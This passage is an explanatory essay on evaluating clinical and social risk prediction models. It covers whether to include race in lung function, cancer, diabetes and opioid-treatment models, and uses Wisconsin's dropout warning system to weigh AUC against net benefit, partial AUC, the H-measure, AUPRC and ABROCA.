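The last Hispanic figure is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Counting changes in both directions, 12.5 million people would get a different result for breathing impairment, and 413,000 veterans would get different payments. About 216,000 Black veterans would gain an average of roughly $5,100 a year, and 150,000 white veterans would lose roughly $3,500. The changes would redistribute $1.94 billion a year in total.

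A worse lung function result can bring a Black patient more compensation or earlier treatment, but it can also rule out a job as a firefighter. Diao's team cites research in which surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend removing a Black patient's lung cancer. That could spare some patients a dangerous operation and deny others a cure. With race-neutral results, Black and Asian patients on the 2020 waiting list for lung transplants would have moved up 21 places on average, and white and Hispanic patients would have moved down four. The US has since stopped using spirometry to set transplant priority.

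The actual effects may be smaller than estimated. According to Madhusoodanan, the VA questioned the estimates, and medical societies can recommend the new equation but can't make anyone use it. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, has adopted it and reports that Khazanchi and colleagues called in 2025 for remedies for people whose disability ratings the old equation had lowered.

### Disease found or false alarms?

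The AUCs can't show whether the new diagnoses among Black patients are correct. At the usual cutoff for an abnormal result, the race-neutral equation flagged more Black participants who had health problems, but also more who didn't. It flagged fewer white and Hispanic participants, both with and without health problems. Each group's ROC curve stayed nearly the same, but the cutoff now fell at a different point on it.

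Chang, Burkle and colleagues (2025), in *Race-Specific and Race-Neutral Equations for Lung Function and Asthma Diagnosis*, tested 1,533 children. Among Black children with asthma or its symptoms, the race-neutral equation identified reduced lung function in two to four times as many as the race-specific equation did. This suggests that the race-specific equation classified some children with disease as normal. But any change that labels more children abnormal will find more who are sick, so this gain needs to be weighed against the number of healthy Black children who are now labeled abnormal.

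*Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* reinterpreted tests from a safety-net hospital and found the same pattern in ordinary patients. With these equations, fewer Black patients and more white and Hispanic patients had normal results.

Wallbanks (2026), in *Reply to Cooper and Stanojevic*, accepts that doctors have a racist history of using these equations, but asks whether the profession is ready to ignore differences in lung size related to ancestry. If healthy Black people have somewhat smaller lungs for their height, a norm shared by all races will label some of them ill. Diao's team answers that the "healthy" volunteers whose measurements set the norms may not all have been healthy. If polluted air or poverty had damaged the lungs of Black volunteers more often than those of others, an equation that treats the Black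 average as normal would hide the damage.

### Cancer recurrence with and without race

After surgery for bowel cancer, doctors use follow-up tests and visits to check whether the cancer has returned. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) predicted recurrence within three years for 4,230 patients in Southern California. The cancer returned in 9.5% of white patients, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients.

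They compared four models:

- **Race-neutral:** leaves race out.
- **Race-sensitive:** includes race and lets its effect vary with the stage of the cancer.
- **Interaction:** lets the effect of every feature vary with race.
- **Race-stratified:** fits a separate model for each group.

| AUC | All | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian and Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-neutral | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
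| Race-sensitive | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Interaction | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Race-stratified | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The last two models did worse, probably because the minority groups were too small to support so many separate weights. The first two have the same overall AUC. Khor and colleagues then flagged everyone with a predicted risk above 5%, a low threshold that reflects how much worse it is to miss a recurrence than to order an unnecessary test:

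| | All | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian and Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrences missed, race-neutral | 7.2% | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, race-sensitive | 7.3% | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False positive rate, race-neutral | 68% | 69% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
| False positive rate, race-sensitive | 70% | 64% | 75% | 76% | 82% |

By a rough calculation, each model misses about 34 recurrences. About 17 of those are in white patients when the model includes race and about seven when it doesn't, so removing race moves around ten missed recurrences from white patients to everyone else. The numbers in each group are small. The drop from 10.0% to 1.6% among Asian and Pacific Islander patients is about five people, and it comes with many more false alarms.

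Removing race also worsened calibration for Black patients. Their calibration slope was 1.09 with race in the model and 1.51 without it. A slope of 1 means that predicted risks are spread out by the right amount, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close together. The race-neutral model therefore tended to predict too much risk for low-risk Black patients and too little for high-risk ones.

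Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures, among them AUC. The AUC part of that claim is weak. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest AUC shrank from 0.073 to 0.047, but mainly because AUC fell for Black patients, who had the highest. To two decimal places, AUC didn't rise for any group.

### Net benefit

The race-sensitive model misses fewer recurrences in minority patients but flags more of these patients unnecessarily. Deciding whether that is worthwhile requires weighting the two kinds of error, and net benefit is calculated with weights set by the threshold.

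Suppose a patient with a risk of exactly t is indifferent between having the test and not having it. By Provost and Fawcett's rule, a false alarm is then t/(1 − t) times as bad as a miss. Counting each true positive as 1, net benefit in a group of n people is

TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. At a 5% threshold, t/(1 − t) is 1/19, so 19 false positives cancel out one detected recurrence, compared with four at a 20% threshold.

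Here are two made-up models that each sort 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the event, into three risk levels:

| Risk level | Model A: event | Model A: no event | Model B: event | Model B: no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| Medium | 50 | 270 | 22 | 270 |
| Low | 20 | 540 | 28 | 540 |

Model A has an AUC of 0.720 and Model B 0.724. If predicted risk matches actual risk at each level, both models flag the top two levels at a 5% threshold. Model A's net benefit is 80/1,000 − (360/1,000) × 1/19 = 0.061. Model B's is 72/1,000 minus the same penalty, or 0.053. Model A finds eight more patients per 1,000 than Model B, with no extra false alarms. Model B is hardly better than flagging everyone, which also gives a net benefit of about 0.053.

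At a 20% threshold, both models flag only the top level. Model A's net benefit is now 0.030 − 0.090 × 1/4 = 0.0075, and Model B's is 0.0275, so Model B is better. A decision curve shows at which thresholds each model is worth using. It plots net benefit across the range of thresholds that patients or doctors might reasonably choose, alongside the net benefit of flagging everyone and of flagging nobody.

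Khor and colleagues report net benefit at 5% as a percentage of the highest value possible in each group:

| Patients | Race-neutral model | Race-sensitive model | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62.7 | 60.4 | 50.5 |
| Black | 72.5 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| Hispanic | 65.2 | 66.2 | 67.5 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 65.7 | 67.5 | 62.3 |
| All | 65.4 | 64.6 | 59.8 |

On this measure, removing race hurts Asian, Pacific Islander and Hispanic patients slightly but helps Black and white patients. For Hispanic patients, testing everyone beats both models. The differences are small and the table gives no margins of error, so the table is weak evidence for either side. It does show that a lower miss rate for Black patients isn't enough to make the race-sensitive model better for them.

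### How many decisions does race change?

Race can make predictions much more accurate without changing many decisions. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) predicted diabetes from age and body mass index, without race, in a survey of about 18,000 Americans. About 2% of Asian Americans with a predicted risk of 1% had diabetes, compared with just under 1.5% of White Americans with a predicted risk of 2%.

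To value these errors, Coots and colleagues set the cost of a screening test at 1 unit and the benefit of finding diabetes at 70. Screening is then worthwhile when a person's risk is above 1/70, or about 1.4%. An Asian American with a predicted risk of 1% and a true risk of 2% misses a test with a net benefit of 70 × 0.02 − 1 = 0.4 units. If a test costs $100, that is a loss of $40.

Few people lose even that much, because most get the same advice either way:

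| | Same advice with and without race | Average gain from including race |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.70 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 |

The white patients gain by avoiding unnecessary tests. Averaged over the whole population, the gain is only about $1.50 per person, because race changes the advice only for people close to the threshold, and for them the test's value is close to its cost.

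Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, repeated the exercise with established models for three other diseases. Their net benefit is the formula above multiplied by 1 − t, because they charge the cost of treatment to everyone who is treated:

| Disease and decision | Threshold | Same decision | Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | Gain from adding race |
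|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease: statins | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer: preventive drugs | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer: CT scan | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

Black people gained most from including race in the heart model, Asian people in the breast cancer model and Hispanic people in the lung cancer model. No group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any disease.

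The gains are small only if the threshold is the risk at which a patient is indifferent. If a shortage forces doctors to turn away people who would clearly benefit, a wrong ranking does much more harm. In the diabetes example, suppose there are only enough tests for people above a 6% risk. Someone whose true risk is 8% but whom the model puts at 5% would miss a test worth 70 × 0.08 − 1 = 4.6 units, or $460. In the heart example, if only the riskiest quarter could get statins, including race would gain Black patients about 80 per 10,000.

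Coots and colleagues also assumed that the models with race were correct, and made the race-free versions by averaging those models' predictions across races. Under that assumption, including race can only help. They acknowledge that a refitted model with other features correlated with race might lose less.

### A breast cancer model that overlooks Black women

Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, found that race changes many more decisions in a model that estimates a woman's six-year risk of advanced breast cancer. The model helps decide how often she should have a mammogram and whether she needs extra imaging. They tested the model with and without race on records from 931,186 women.

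| | With race | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, all women | 0.682 | 0.677 |
| AUC, Black women | 0.653 | 0.656 |
| Predicted cases per actual case, Black women | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Predicted cases per actual case, Asian women | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Black women rated intermediate or high risk | 58.5% | 24.1% |
| Black women with advanced cancer who had that rating | 75.3% | 47.5% |
| Asian women with advanced cancer who had that rating | 6.1% | 16.7% |

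All the figures except the AUCs are for women screened every year. A developer who checked only AUC would see it fall by 0.005 overall and rise slightly for Black women. But the share of Black women with advanced cancer whose rating prompts extra screening would drop from about three quarters to just under half.

Black women in the study developed advanced cancer at a rate of 0.083% a year, or about five in 1,000 over six years. Removing race would therefore take the rating away from 344 of every 1,000 Black women, including one or two who would develop advanced cancer. The average risk among those 344 women is about 0.4%, slightly above the cutoff of 0.38%.

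That fits the pattern Coots and colleagues describe, but the loss may not be small. The cutoff marks the riskiest quarter of women in the data and wasn't chosen as the point where the harms of extra screening equal the benefits. If extra imaging is worthwhile at risks well below the cutoff, losing the rating could do these women serious harm.

### Opioid treatment: the same flag can help or intrude

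The US government collects records from clinics that treat opioid addiction with medication such as methadone. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) used 366,825 of these records to predict who would drop out early. Its best model had an AUC of 0.690 for white patients and 0.673 for Black patients.

At the threshold they used, the error rates were much further apart. Among patients who didn't drop out early, the model flagged 57% of Black patients and 30% of white patients. Among those who did, the share it flagged was 23 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients. The actual rates of early dropout were much closer, at 60% for Black patients and 53% for white patients.

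| | AUC, all patients | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, white |
|---|---|---|---|
| With race | 0.689 | 56.9% | 30.1% |
| Without race | 0.688 | 47.5% | 31.9% |

Removing race lowered AUC by 0.001 and cut the gap in false positive rates from 27 percentage points to 16. In a test set of about 110,000 records, this change meant roughly 650 fewer false positives for Black patients and 780 more for white patients. The remaining gap presumably comes from features that vary with race, such as age and injection drug use.

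Removing age had the opposite effect. AUC fell by only 0.0001, but the false positive rate for patients over 55 rose from 41% to 48%, while the rate for patients under 25 fell slightly. Older patients stay in treatment longer than their other features suggest, so a model without age may overestimate their risk of dropping out.

It isn't clear which model treats Black patients better, because a flag could lead to help, such as a reminder call, counselling or transport, or to closer monitoring. If it leads to help, the main concern is patients who drop out without being flagged. Removing race probably means more Black patients are missed this way, but the comparison of the models with and without race covers only false positives.

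Wang and colleagues also tried three methods that adjust a model to equalise error rates. Giving some training records more weight than others cut the gap in false positive rates to about three points, by lowering the rate for Black patients to 37% and raising it for white patients to 34%. The other two methods also narrowed the gap, but they often increased errors for at least one group, and sometimes both.

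### The argument for using race

In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), the economist Charles Manski argues that doctors should use race if it adds predictive power, because a patient deciding whether to have a scan or take a drug wants the most accurate estimate of their own risk. He says doctors don't need to establish a plausible causal mechanism behind a racial difference, which critics ask about, because the decision depends on how high the risk is and not on what causes it.

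This argument is strongest when the patient's decision affects nobody else and the outcome is definite, such as a cancer coming back. It is weaker for lung function. Including race improves predictions of how much air the healthy people in the reference data breathe out, but a disability board wants to know how damaged a person's lungs are. The board can't tell from an accurate prediction of the average whether that average is healthy.

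Another argument is that race can compensate for poor records. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* applies this argument to family history, which medical records capture less well for Black patients. Suppose 10% of patients in each group have a close relative with bowel cancer, but the records show this for 90% of the affected white patients and only half of the affected Black patients. Among patients recorded as having no family history, about 1% of white patients and 5% of Black patients actually have one. A model without race gives a record of no family history the same weight for both groups, even though it is less reliable for Black patients.

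### The argument for leaving it out

In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor describes finishing a half-hour visit built around the patient's concerns, then seeing the question "Black, White, or other?" on the computer and having to guess or ask. For people who object to such questions, the harms include lost trust and the risk that patients and doctors come to see race as a biological cause of disease. Race categories are also crude, and someone with parents of two races may not fit any of them.

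Coots and colleagues take this side seriously even though their own estimates favour race-aware models. They argue that if using race makes patients trust doctors less, the small clinical gains may not justify using it. That conclusion is reasonable for a diabetes test that most people could have anyway, but much harder to accept when treatment is scarce.

Khor and colleagues describe the dispute as one between two kinds of fairness. Fairness in treatment means that patients with the same clinical features get the same care whatever their race. Fairness in outcome means giving more care to a group whose health is worse, which may require knowing patients' race. They note that researchers have sometimes satisfied both by replacing race with other features without making predictions worse for any group.

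The American Heart Association dropped race from its heart-risk equations and used features such as kidney disease, the severity of diabetes and an index of local deprivation, as *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations* explains. Singapore still uses ethnicity in its own score.

Another compromise keeps race in the model but prevents it from counting against anyone. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer* considers offering scans to people whose predicted average gain is at least 16.2 days of life. Removing race made the model underestimate lung cancer risk for African Americans and life expectancy for Hispanic and Asian Americans, so people in all three groups who would benefit could lose their scans. But keeping race excluded some African Americans, because the model predicted a shorter life expectancy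 for them and so a gain of only about 15.5 days. The proposed rule offers these people scans too, so no group loses eligibility, but the health system has to pay for more scans.

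## Wisconsin's school dropout warnings and the dispute over whether AUC is at fault

In 2012 Wisconsin launched a risk model to find students who might not finish high school on time. The state meant its flags to bring students help, such as tutoring or counselling, whereas a flag in a bail court or a child welfare agency can do harm. The model had a fairly high AUC, yet an evaluation covering most of a decade found no clear effect on graduation. The case became part of a dispute over whether AUC itself misleads public agencies.

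### How the warnings worked

The Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) gave students in grades 6 to 9 a score from 0 to 100, which was their estimated percentage chance of graduating within four years of entering high school. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page lists attendance, suspensions, changes of school and state exam results as the main inputs. The model used more than 40 features in total, including race, gender, disability, family income and facts about each student's school.

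Each score had a margin of error, usually about 3 points. The system labelled a student high risk if the score plus the margin was below 78.5, low risk if the score minus the margin was above 78.5, and moderate risk otherwise. The department advised schools to look at high-risk students first, but schools could set their own thresholds.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 students who had scores in eighth grade. The AUC was 0.80, lower than the 0.86 that the system's developer had estimated in 2015. Their percentages give roughly these results for every 1,000 students:

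| Label | Students | Graduated on time | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Moderate risk | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Low risk | 830 | 805 | 25 |

About half of the students who didn't graduate on time had the high-risk label, but seven in ten students with the label did graduate on time.

### Two opposite complaints about race

In April 2023 The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, reported that the system's false positive rates were much higher for Black and Latino students than for white students. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, who summarise the investigation, add that the labels were often wrong and stigmatised students, and that educators had little training in using the system.

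Perdomo and colleagues found what looks like the opposite problem. Non-white students with an 80% chance of graduating scored around 60, while white students with the same chance scored around 35. A school that worked up from the lowest score would help the white students first. Both scores are well inside the high-risk range, so the order matters only if a school can't help every student labeled high-risk.

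The two findings are compatible because the base rates are so different. In 2019–20, about 6% of white students and 25% of Black students in Wisconsin did not graduate on time. Suppose the label catches half of these students in each group, and is right for 30% of the white students who get it and 45% of the Black students. Chouldechova's identity then gives false positive rates of 7% for white students and 20% for Black students. The label is more reliable for Black students, but those who will graduate on time are still nearly three times as likely to get it as white students who will.

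As with the flags for opioid patients, which complaint matters more depends on whether the label brings the student help, such as a tutor, or mainly lowers teachers' expectations.

### Did the label help anyone?

To estimate the label's effect, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a threshold. With a margin of 3 points, a student with a score of 75.4 got the high-risk label and one with 75.6 got the moderate label. Students with such close scores are otherwise very similar, so a gap in their graduation rates is probably due to the label. The researchers fitted a line on each side of the threshold, using only students within one point of it, and measured the jump between the lines.

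| Change in label | Students | Effect on graduation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

A gain of 4.8 points would be large, about the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the estimate is too imprecise to show that there was any gain. It fell to 2.4 points when Perdomo and colleagues doubled the width of the window, though they consider the result insensitive to the width. The estimates for girls, non-White students and students from low-income families were also below 4.8 points, but these are even less precise.

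Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues write that the system "had no impact on graduation rates", which is stronger than the evidence supports. The standard error was about 3.5 points, so the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was around 10 points. The study also compared one label with another, so it couldn't measure a benefit that students received under either label. It also couldn't measure any benefit to students with much lower scores.

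But other trials make a large effect unlikely. Perdomo and colleagues describe a randomised trial in 73 schools, where a similar warning system slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

Nobody can tell which kinds of help worked in Wisconsin. About two thirds of districts looked at the scores each year, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that there was no prescriptive guidance for acting on them and no systematic data on what schools did in response.

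### What individual records added

Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether the state needed individual risk scores. They trained one model only on facts about a student's school and district, such as average test scores, local income and spending per pupil. A second model also used individual features, including race, disability, discipline, attendance and test scores. They tested both on about 40,000 other students.

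The individual features raised AUC by 0.082, from about 0.80 to 0.89. Removing them therefore costs more AUC than any of the removals in the bail, prison, child welfare, medical or mortgage data. The students whom each model ranked in the riskiest 11% compare as follows:

| | All features | School and district only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores below the state average | 1.1 standard deviations | 0.7 standard deviations |
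| Male | 63% | 52.5% |

Out of 1,000 students, each model picks 110. The model with all the features picks about 43 who won't graduate on time, compared with 35 for the simpler model.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference doesn't matter. If help raises every student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, giving it to 110 students produces 5.5 more graduates from either list. This assumes the help works equally well for both groups. If it instead works for one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate, the full model's list yields 5.4 more graduates and the simpler model's list yields 4.4. If help works best for students who are only slightly behind, the simpler model's list could be better, because its students have better attendance and test scores. We can't tell which list is better from the AUC difference or the Wisconsin data.

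The simpler model misses struggling students in good schools. About 10% of the test students were outside its riskiest group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. But targeting schools allows kinds of help that individual scores don't, such as smaller classes. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of the students who left without a diploma.

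Removing each student's race from the model would not remove all information about race. Guesses about whether a student was White, based only on school and district data, were wrong 17% of the time, compared with 25% for always guessing the more common answer. Race also added little to a model that already included information about the student's school. When Perdomo and colleagues added one kind of individual information at a time, attendance helped most and race ranked ninth of 12.

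That weakens the legal case for using race. The Markup (2023) quoted Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who said that a government's use of race must be "narrowly tailored to achieve a compelling government interest." Preventing dropouts may well be such an interest, but the state would struggle to show that it needed to use race to prevent them.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. It told districts in a letter that it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of staff and students. In August 2026, its website still described the scores as unavailable.

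### Thresholds and partial AUC

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, three of whom worked at the ACLU, use Wisconsin as one of several cases against relying on AUC. Five researchers who work on predictive models, including Baker and Bosch, replied in 2024 with *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*. They argue that the problems are real but that AUC doesn't cause them. Two of the five had helped develop dropout models that schools use at scale.

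The first complaint is that AUC does not show which threshold was chosen. Wisconsin's high-risk label had a false positive rate of about 8%, so about 92% of the width of the ROC plot describes thresholds that would flag more of the students who went on to graduate.

Here are two made-up models that each divide 1,000 students, 100 of whom won't graduate on time, into a higher-risk and a lower-risk group:

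| | Higher risk: won't graduate | Higher risk: will graduate | Lower risk: won't graduate | Lower risk: will graduate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 80 | 420 | 20 | 480 |
| Model J | 40 | 60 | 60 | 840 |

Models J and G both have an AUC of 0.67. If a district has tutors for 100 students, using Model J to assign them would reach 40 students who won't otherwise graduate. Picking 100 students at random from Model G's higher-risk group would reach about 16.

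Baker and colleagues accept that some thresholds matter more than others, and suggest using partial AUC, the area under only part of the ROC curve, such as where the false positive rate is at most 10%. Dividing that area by the width of the range gives the average true positive rate there, which is 9% for Model G and 27% for Model J.

They give two good reasons for using a range instead of a single threshold. Next year's students will differ from those in the test data, and a school may offer several kinds of help that call for different thresholds. But someone has to choose the range, and that means discussing which thresholds are acceptable, as Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues want. Their criticism of full AUC is sound, and partial AUC is a sensible way to address it.

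Baker and colleagues also argue that developers need a single number to rank models. Net benefit is a single number too, and it makes the relative harm of each error explicit.

### Rare events

AUC is noisy when the event is rare, as Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues say, but the alternatives are often noisier. The noise comes mainly from having few positives, and looking at a single threshold adds to it. For an AUC of 0.75 measured on 1,000 people, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.015 with 500 positives and 0.041 with 50. A true positive rate of 50%, estimated from the same 50 positives, has a standard error of 0.071.

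Baker and colleagues are mostly right on this point, but they wrongly claim there is no formula for the confidence interval of accuracy. Accuracy is a proportion, so its standard error is about √[a(1 − a)/n] for accuracy a among n people. But a precise accuracy figure isn't much help when the event is rare, because even a model that flags nobody has high accuracy.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also estimate a model's error rate from its AUC, assuming that the model is equally likely to misclassify anyone. For PATTERN's violence tool, with an AUC of about 0.77 and a base rate of 15%, they get an error rate of about 7.5%. That is far too low. If the scores follow bell curves, no threshold brings the error rate below about 14%, which is hardly better than the 15% from flagging nobody.

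### Calibration, fairness and "accuracy"

Both sides agree that AUC doesn't measure calibration. Baker and colleagues reply that accuracy doesn't either, and recommend adding a measure that does, such as squared error. Wisconsin needed such a measure because an AUC of 0.80 did not show that its scores were poorly calibrated. The department's website said that a student with a score of 60 resembled past students who had graduated on time 60% of the time. In the evaluation, about 80% of non-White students with that score graduated on time, and the rate was even higher for White students. Perdomo and colleagues call this harmless because schools mainly use the order of the scores, but a teacher who takes the number literally will underestimate the student's chance of graduating on time.

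Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues have the stronger argument on fairness. They object to agencies calling a tool neutral because its AUC is similar across racial groups. Baker and colleagues answer that no common performance measure ensures fairness, and that any fairness criterion involves trade-offs when base rates differ. That is a fair point about choosing a model, but it doesn't justify treating similar AUCs as evidence of neutrality. False positive rates for each group can reveal a disparity that equal AUCs don't show, as they did for COMPAS.

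Baker and colleagues add that a high AUC is useful if developers later set a separate threshold for each group, because the model must then work well at several thresholds. This argument applies wherever the law allows such thresholds.

They also object that their opponents judge AUC by accuracy. This is a good criticism of the ten-person ranking example, which counts a model as worse because it classifies fewer people correctly. But Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues recommend choosing measures to suit the task, which "may or may not include AUC", rather than replacing AUC with accuracy.

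Part of the dispute is over whether AUC should be described as "accuracy". A federally funded report on school warning systems described AUCs of 0.75 to 0.92 as moderate to high accuracy. Baker and colleagues defend this as ordinary language for a general audience, and note that a more technical report on the same models used nine measures. But a general audience is most likely to misunderstand the term. Someone who hears that DEWS had an accuracy of 0.80 won't guess that 70% of the students it labelled high risk graduated on time.

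### Who is to blame when help doesn't work

Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how ineffective help or poorly trained teachers could be AUC's fault. They are right, because using a different measure of prediction would not have given Wisconsin's schools more tutors.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues argue more convincingly that good predictive performance is weak evidence that a system works. Wisconsin ran DEWS for more than ten years without systematically recording what schools did with the scores. Better records, or a trial that randomly selected which schools received the scores, would have been more useful than another measure of how well the model ranked students.

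### Hand's argument about error costs

In 2009, the statistician David Hand made a more technical objection in *Measuring classifier performance*. He argued that comparing models by AUC amounts to weighting errors differently for each model.

Scale the costs so that a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. If c is 0.1, a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The best rule is then to flag everyone whose risk is above c. With p for the base rate, the argument goes as follows:

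1. The average loss per person at a given threshold is p × (1 − c) × (1 − TPR) + (1 − p) × c × FPR.
2. An agency may not know c exactly, so it could average the lowest achievable loss over a range of plausible values.
3. Suppose it draws those values by picking people at random and setting c equal to each person's risk according to a calibrated version of the model. The average loss is then exactly 2p(1 − p)(1 − AUC).

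Ranking models by AUC is therefore the same as ranking them by average loss, but with values of c that come from each model's own predictions. For Models G and J, they are:

| | Risk level used as c | Weight | Harm of a miss relative to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 4% | 50% | 24 times |
| Model G | 16% | 50% | 5 times |
| Model J | 7% | 90% | 14 times |
| Model J | 40% | 10% | 1.5 times |

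The average loss is 0.06 for both models, which is why their AUCs are equal. But the harm of overlooking a struggling student shouldn't depend on which software the school bought. The models differ when misses are weighed against false alarms in the same way for both. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the lowest loss is 0.040 with Model G and 0.045 with Model J. If it is four times as bad, the lowest losses are 0.080 and 0.060.

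Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same distribution of c for every model. His default distribution is a bell-like curve centred on equal costs, with only about 10% of its weight on cases where a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. The H-measure would therefore be a poor choice for dropout warnings unless a school changed the default.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri replied in 2011, in *A coherent interpretation of AUC as a measure of aggregated classification performance*. They traced the problem to Hand's assumption that the agency always picks the best threshold for its costs. Suppose instead that c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the agency uses a randomly chosen person's score as the threshold, whatever c is. The average loss is then

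p(1 − p)(1 − AUC) + [p² + (1 − p)²]/4

Only the AUC depends on the model here, so the comparison is consistent. If the threshold is a random person's score, the share of people flagged is equally likely to be anything from none to all. This might suit a developer who has no idea how many people an agency will be able to help.

Both derivations are correct, but they describe different decisions. Hand's objection applies to an agency that sets its threshold by weighing how harmful each kind of error is. The reply justifies using AUC for an agency that can't do this, but few agencies are as uncertain as it assumes. Wisconsin gave the high-risk label to about 11% of students every year, so it had no reason to care how the model would perform if it flagged 70%.

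Flach and colleagues recommend the area under the cost curve for people who want to assume the best threshold. This area is the lowest loss averaged evenly over all values of c. It is 0.043 for Model G, 0.040 for Model J and 0.045 with no model.

### Precision and recall

Baker and colleagues consider it a strength that AUC stays the same when only the base rate changes. The drawback is that AUC doesn't show how the share of correct flags changes with the base rate. DEWS's high-risk label had a true positive rate of about 48% and a false positive rate of about 8%. At those rates, about 31% of flags are correct when 7% of students don't graduate on time, but only about 6% would be correct if the base rate were 1%.

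Many researchers therefore prefer the precision-recall curve for rare events. Precision is another name for positive predictive value, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes, and the area under it is called AUPRC. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the base rate.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the idea that AUPRC is generally better for rare events. They show that the two measures can be written in nearly the same form:

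AUC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of (FPR / share of people flagged)

Each average is taken over thresholds set at each positive's score in turn. The main difference is that one divides by the share of cases flagged. This share is small near the top of the ranking, so dividing by it makes false positives there count for much more.

Take ten people ranked from highest risk to lowest, with three positives:

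`- + + - - - - - + -`

The AUC is 0.62 and the AUPRC is 0.50. Swapping the first two people corrects one mistake, and so does swapping the eighth and ninth. Either swap raises AUC to 0.67, but the first raises AUPRC to 0.67 and the second only to 0.51. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally. AUPRC suits an agency that can help only the few people ranked highest, whether or not the event is rare. If missing anyone is very harmful, mistakes further down the ranking matter more, and AUPRC gives them too little weight.

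This matters for fairness because people from a group with a higher base rate tend to score higher, so correcting mistakes among them raises AUPRC more. McDermott and colleagues prove that if the scores are calibrated for the group with the lower base rate, and that base rate approaches zero, the correction that raises AUPRC most almost certainly involves two people from the other group.

The proof doesn't show how different the base rates must be in practice, so the paper also includes simulations. These used groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly chose the best of 15 random reshufflings of the ranking. Choosing by AUC improved the ranking within both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it for the group with the higher base rate and made it worse for the other. In four real datasets, including COMPAS, the results were mixed when base rates were similar but mostly fitted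 the theory when the rates were further apart.

McDermott and colleagues call this discriminatory and advise against using AUPRC wherever fairness between groups matters. That is too sweeping. In Wisconsin the group with the higher base rate is Black students, and a measure that rewards ranking them more accurately could direct help to those who need it most. In a hospital, the same measure could lead to worse predictions for a group in which the disease is rare. AUPRC also shouldn't be compared between groups with different base rates, because even random scores would give an AUPRC of about 0.25 for Wisconsin's Black students and 0.06 for its white students.

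### ABROCA: the area between two groups' curves

Education researchers often measure fairness with the absolute between-ROC area (ABROCA), which Gardner, Brooks and Baker introduced in 2019. *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (2022) gives the formula as

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC₁(t) − ROC₂(t)| dt

Here ROC₁(t) and ROC₂(t) are the two groups' true positive rates when the false positive rate is t. The result ranges from 0, when the curves are identical, to 1.

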